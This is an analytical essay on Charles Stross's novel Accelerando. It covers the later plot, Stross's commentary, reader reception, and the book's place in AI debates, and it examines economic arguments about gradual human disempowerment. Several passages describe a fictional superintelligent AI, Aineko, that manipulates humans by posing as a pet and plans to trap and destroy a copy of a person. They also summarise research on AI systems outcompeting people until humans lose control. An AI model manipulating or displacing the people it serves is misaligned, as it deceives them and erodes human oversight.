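He proposes to store as many people as possible as data and send them through a router. Saturn can't afford a fast ship big enough for everyone, even as uploads, and the Offspring could easily catch a slow one. The uploaded spiny lobsters that he rescued in the novel's first chapter have fetched a router seed and are trying to hatch it about thirty light-hours away. One of them, now a starship three kilometres long, will also carry backups out of the system at a tenth of the speed of light. In return, the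 lobsters want human explorers to map the network and warn them of threats.

The campaign takes about three minutes, during which some six million copies of Amber canvass the voters individually. The conservatives win easily. About four-fifths of the population are reconstructed dead people or old-timers from Earth, and Sirhan wonders whether the Offspring sent the dead to stop Saturn's inhabitants from spending their resources on an escape.

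Amber's side could have kept new arrivals in storage instead of giving them bodies. Amber objected that the next step would be to deny them the vote, and that Saturn's society rests on the idea that "less competent intelligences", by which she means people like herself, deserve consideration. Pamela's complaint depends on the same principle, because if the Offspring are wrong to discard people for being slow, the people of Saturn are wrong to discard anyone slower than they are. Amber may have lost the election because she stuck to it. Rita concludes that "Democracy is a bad fit for lifeboats," but she worries about everyone they will leave behind, and she tells Sirhan to stop thinking of them as masses to manipulate.

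The losers make their own plans. Sirhan refuses to stake his whole future on Manfred's aliens and decides to split himself, with one copy for the archive, one to explore and one to raise a family.

### Around other stars

*Survivor* (Stross, 2005) is set nearly two centuries after the family left. The remaining recognisable humans have spread across a hundred light-years and live in hollow asteroids and spinning cylinders, many of them around brown dwarfs. The settlers don't trust the routers with their minds, so they have stripped out the routers' wormholes to use as doors between habitats light-years apart. They live very comfortably but are still very poor compared with the Offspring.

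So at least some people could escape, but Stross doesn't say what happened to those who voted to stay. The relapse Manfred predicted still hasn't come after about three times as long as he allowed. Stross doesn't fully explain why, though he remarks that there seem to be "advantages to not being too intelligent". Burnt-out Matrioshka brains litter space, much as Amber's theory would predict, but the one around the Sun is still running.

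Storage turned out to be a good way to survive. The first settlers didn't want to waste resources on habitats with air and gravity, so Sirhan and Rita spent about a century as data and came back when there was somewhere to bring up children. A temple of history now keeps copies of the dead for their relatives to consult. Manfred is stored there, and he forgets each conversation as soon as it ends.

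The temple even attracts Aineko, by now far cleverer than any human, as a customer. Aineko has received a message from a copy of Manfred who left with the explorers. The message is supposed to reveal who built the router network and why, but Aineko suspects a trap and needs another copy of Manfred to judge whether it is genuine. Aineko won't use its own model of him, which contains too much information about Aineko, and it can't break into the temple to steal a copy, so it has to bargain. Sirhan was right that a far greater mind might want an authentic human record, but Aineko plans to shut the copy in with the message, get a yes or no, and then destroy the copy.

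Part of the payment is Pamela. She refused backups all her life, but Aineko remembers her well enough to rebuild her, including her memory of stealing the capsule. Pamela had said the old should make way for the new, and she had done so herself, but Aineko brings her back as payment without asking her. She and Manfred, who parted as enemies, leave together.

Amber has gone to the edge of the observable universe, and this time she has left no copy behind. Her expedition isn't due back for about 10¹⁹ seconds, or 300 billion years, which is more than twenty times the present age of the universe. Aineko disappears without telling the family whether the message was genuine.

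## What Stross and his readers make of it, and whether its economics holds

The novel leaves the family alive and comfortable, and some readers have taken it for an optimistic book. Stross says it only looks like one. In "Crib sheet: Accelerando", a May 2013 blog post, he writes that "horrible things are happening" in the background. Most of humanity dies, and the Vile Offspring then bring people back arbitrarily and in mutilated form. Competition grows until nobody merely human can keep up, and people become "a fat, slow-moving, tasty resource – like the dodo".

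Sirhan's guests had joked about dodos at the banquet ten years earlier. The comparison suits the story because nobody set out to exterminate the dodo. Sailors ate some of the birds, but the rats and pigs that came ashore with them probably did more harm.

Stross has since gone further. In 2025 he commented on *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that discusses the dangers of advanced AI. The post recommends the novel as a picture of life in a world where AI improves gradually and no single system takes over. Stross replied that the book was "a lot less optimistic" than that. He explained that the narrator is Aineko, which looks like a cat because people are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a pet, and that the survivors in the last chapter are simulations Aineko runs for its own reasons. In May 2026, posting as cstross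 on the technology forum Hacker News, he wrote that by the end "our entire species is extinct".

The text supports some of this. The narrator addresses the reader as "human" and later as "little tapeworm", and calls the settlers around the brown dwarf "an anthropic infestation", so the narrator probably isn't human. But if Aineko is simulating everyone in "Survivor", it would already have Manfred, so it is odd that it has to bargain with the family for a copy of him. Plenty of attentive readers missed the idea. The LessWrong poster admitted having missed or forgotten it, and DD-B's *Book Note* (2005), which calls the novel excellent, remarks that "we never get any explanation of the cat".

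Stross also told LessWrong that most of humanity is dead by "Elector". But there are still billions of people in that chapter, and most of those with bodies live on Earth. His claim makes more sense if he counts people who changed among the dead. Halfway through the novel, about ten billion people are alive, and eight in ten of them join in the transformation. If Sirhan is right that nobody comes through Economics 2.0 as a conscious human being, most of those eight billion are gone, even if something is still running under their names.

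### What Stross expects of AI

Stross doesn't think any of this will happen. In *The 21st century*, a set of questions and answers about the future, he says of the Singularity, "Forget it." He says it would probably pass by 99.999 per cent of humanity, unless people were unlucky enough to interest it.

Readers of *Accelerando* kept writing to Stross assuming he was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot", according to a passage the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Stross on Singularity*. He answered them in 2011 with the essay "Three arguments against the singularity". He expected no runaway growth in machine intelligence, fast or slow, only "increasingly solicitous machines defining our environment", as Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes him. His reason, given in a longer extract on the programmers' site CodeProject, was that these machines would have no sense of self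 and would treat their owner's needs as their own, so they would be no more likely to turn on the owner deliberately than people are to shoot themselves in the head. He didn't rule out uploading, but he expected long theological arguments over it.

In the same essay he attacks economic libertarianism, which he says rests on a crude nineteenth-century picture of human behaviour and would end in failure or in "post-industrial feudalism". That attack is hard to reconcile with reading Economics 2.0 as an ideal. Economics 2.0 allocates resources better than any market and has no use for people, so it looks more like that crude picture carried to its conclusion.

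By the end of 2017 Stross was more worried about existing companies, which he described as slow artificial intelligences in *Dude, you broke the future*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Germany. *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025), an essay on AI and education, highlights his comparison of companies to the AI in a well-known thought experiment, which is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. A company pursues profit in a similar way, and it can replace any employee who objects. The bailiffs in "Curator" are companies with no employees. In the talk's abstract, which Boing Boing (2017) reprinted, Stross also criticises science fiction writers for taking stories of progress at face value and not asking what hidden agenda they serve.

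In 2023 Stross turned to the people who read those stories. *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023) reports on a talk he gave in Stuttgart that November, "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus". The talk's title comes from a joke by the writer Alex Blechman about a company that proudly builds the thing a novel warned against. A month later, in an essay for *Scientific American*, Stross accused Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Peter Thiel and others of mistaking "cautionary tales and entertainments for a road map". He says writers like him are entertainers who need to earn a living, and any foresight is accidental.

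The blogger Noah Smith replied in *In defense of science fiction* that people do sometimes read warnings as advice. After Michael Lewis exposed the excesses of bond traders in *Liar's Poker*, fans wrote to ask him how to become one. But Smith complains that Stross soon drifts into a different argument. Much of Stross's essay is indeed about the politics of early science fiction, which he considers racist, elitist and friendly to the far right. That would mean that any billionaires who absorbed their ideology from the books didn't misread them. *Accelerando*, which Stross's essay doesn't mention, has both problems to some degree, because Manfred makes dismantling the Moon sound like fun long before anyone suffers for it.

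Stross was just as dismissive of present-day AI in his LessWrong comments. He called it "a hype bubble" and was "pretty certain" it would burst within a few months, but it didn't. He also argued that people who believe in the Singularity have recreated Christianity while thinking they have given it up.

### What readers enjoyed and what they didn't believe

Kirkus Reviews praised the book's "great wit and energy" and said it makes economics seem almost cool. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2011) praised its scale and called it the story of humanity's "transcendence".

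These readers were responding to something in the text. Halfway through, the narrator announces that "Death is abolished, life is triumphant" and that a million human civilisations are flourishing inside the new computers. But a little earlier in the same bulletin, towers of airborne machinery are removing the last traces of physical civilisation from most of Europe, while about two billion mostly unmodified people struggle in the wreckage. The narrator is equally cheerful about both, so a reader who trusts the voice will come away exhilarated.

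Some of the cheerfulness may also come from Stross's sources. A reviewer on the blog *The Stone City* wrote in August 2005 that the early chapters draw heavily on *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to the Singularity. The reviewer thought the book excited and shallow.

The characters get less praise. The reviewer at Worlds Without End found them only "slightly less cookie cutter" than those in Stross's previous novels. *A Book* says the novel sometimes reads as if Stross had started from a list of cool things to include, and calls it hard to recommend to anyone. Maria (2009) makes a more interesting version of the complaint in *Why you should read Charles Stross*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber. She compares the book to the second half of *Wuthering Heights*, where pale copies of the original characters act out the same drama. She found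 this "less satisfying emotionally", but thought it made readers feel the force of questions about free will and whether a person stays the same over time.

"Curator" is a good test of her view. The Amber whom readers have followed for three chapters never raised Sirhan, and the story shows the marriage that explains his anger only in a few captioned snapshots, so it is hard to grieve for the Amber who did raise him. But Sirhan has the same difficulty, because the woman he wants to blame is dead and the one in front of him is innocent. Pamela, who has no copies, gets the only death scene in the chapter.

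The LessWrong post argues that unaltered people wouldn't survive as well as they do in the last chapter, because a single expansionist power would be enough to take even the poor territory around brown dwarfs. Stross's own reading avoids this objection because it treats the survivors as simulations, which need protection only from whoever runs them. The post and Stross agree that people would lose, but they differ over whether the book shows this.

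One commenter on the post also disputes the economics behind the quiet galaxy. As the commenter remembers the novel, leaving a Matrioshka brain is never profitable, because the economy at home will have changed a billion times before a probe reaches another star. The commenter counters with a chain of contracts. Each is valuable because of the next, which will exist a moment later, and the last gives its owner the distant star. Traders who care only about the next moment could then still fund a probe. The scheme needs every buyer to trust that there will be another buyer, which is hard to expect in an economy whose rules keep being replaced. But Amber's theory allows few exceptions, so the contracts would only have to work occasionally to undermine it.

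### The book in arguments about AI

The novel has found new readers since AI programs began to carry out tasks on their own. In a May 2026 Hacker News discussion titled *Accelerando (2005)*, one reader calls it prophetic and frightening. Manfred's glasses send out software agents to do his research, and when he loses the glasses he hardly knows where he is. The reader thinks such agents have nearly arrived and that this kind of dependence is on its way. In an essay on the novel, Uzwyshyn finds Stross's timeline as revealing where it departs from real events as where it matches them.

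It is harder to show that the book influenced anyone who builds AI. The LessWrong post uses it to help people imagine the later stages of a gradual takeoff, and praises Stross for having had no political outcome in mind. A commenter there suspects that novels like this one encouraged the near-religious Singularity believers of the 2000s, and that this is partly why Stross stopped writing such novels. Another reader recalls on social media that the founder of a newly funded AI start-up was excited to see the beginnings of *Accelerando* coming true. Neither reader identifies the believers or the founder.

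### Could competition alone dispossess people?

Early in the novel, Manfred predicts that people "will be obsolete as economic units within a couple more decades", a line that Bayesian Investor (2005) singled out. Many economists would object that, according to the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because time spent on one job can't be spent on another. However good machines become, they should still gain by leaving some work to people.

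For example, suppose a machine can produce either 1,000 designs or 100 repairs with one kilowatt-hour of electricity. A person, who runs on about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food a day, can produce either one design or ten repairs in a day. The machine gets more out of its energy at both jobs. But it gives up ten designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design, so the person should do the repairs and the machine should stick to designing.

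The trouble is that the wage is too low. The machine could do the person's ten repairs with 0.1 kilowatt-hours, so its owner will never pay more than that. If they agree on 0.08, both sides gain, but the person earns only a thirtieth of a day's food. Cheaper energy doesn't help, because it reduces the value of the wage as fast as it reduces the price of the food. And if giving instructions and checking the work costs the owner more than the 0.02 kilowatt-hours saved, there will be no deal. These costs may be the best explanation of why Economics 2.0 leaves people out. To a mind that runs thousands of times faster, waiting for a human to answer could cost more than the human's work is worth.

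The example assumes that energy is the machine's only cost. If computers were so scarce that the machine time for ten repairs cost as much as 5 kilowatt-hours, the same person could earn two days' food in a day. Comparative advantage can't settle the question by itself, because the answer depends on how expensive computing is compared with the things a body needs.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, puts this into a model of an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. He isn't writing about the novel, and the comparisons with it here aren't his. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, separates "bottleneck" work, without which growth would stall, from "supplementary" work, which growth can do without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work but may leave some of the rest to people. In the long run, output grows in a straight line with computing power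 and labour, which in simplified form means:

*Y* = *aC* + *wL*

Here *Y* is output, *C* is computing power, *L* is labour, *a* is what a unit of computing adds to output and *w* is the wage. The wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to do the worker's job. If *C* keeps growing while *w* and *L* stay constant, labour's share of income, *wL*/*Y*, falls towards zero, even though no worker's pay has been cut.

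This is a gentler future than Stross's. Fortune (2026) summed it up as one where machines never take most people's jobs because the jobs aren't important enough to automate. That sounds more like Stross's Saturn than his inner system. One host of the economics podcast Empiricrafting gave a 71 per cent chance that real wages will be higher a century after such machines arrive, while the other thought it depended too much on the transition to say. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, call his predictions striking and note that they describe a world with abundant computing.

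But a wage tied to the price of computing may not keep up with the price of land. In the story, computers compete with people for land and sunlight, because any rock can become computronium and any sunlight can power it. A wheat field therefore survives only if it is worth more than the processors that could replace it. By "Elector", Earth's plants are already losing out to computing, without any attack on farms.

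In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the same danger without the dismantling of planets. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI seized power, because firms, governments and individuals kept choosing machines that were more competitive than people. In what they call relative disempowerment, people may stay rich, but almost all economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop supplying what they need. Saturn's inhabitants, who are comfortable but have no influence over the inner system, fit relative disempowerment fairly well. The paper's survey of earlier work includes Scott Alexander's idea of automated companies that form a self-sufficient economy,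 which is close to the bailiffs, but it doesn't mention Stross.

People could live on property instead of wages. In the example above, anyone who owned a steady supply of 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day could eat without working. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would last. Governments have mostly looked after their citizens because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and states that live on oil revenue already depend on their people less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have little reason to defend the property of people who contributed nothing. Amber's kingdom in the novel had its own laws and energy to sell, but still went bankrupt. Stross doesn't explain why its customers stopped wanting the energy, though minds that live next to the Sun may not have needed it.

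Property also complicates the idea that competition does all this without violence, because poor people lose their land only if somebody enforces the claims against them. The bailiffs in "Curator" back a lawful claim with a threat to destroy the city, and Pamela remembers compulsory conversions. Competition explains why people in the story have so little to bargain with, but some of what happens to them afterwards is done by force.

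*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while the people around it lose their power. A collapsing society might not be able to keep building better computers. Stross makes the same assumption more boldly. In the novel's 2040s, India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war, a deflationary spiral brings down much of the world's stock market in about fifty hours, and new cults make much of the internet unusable, yet within a few decades the machines are taking Mercury apart.
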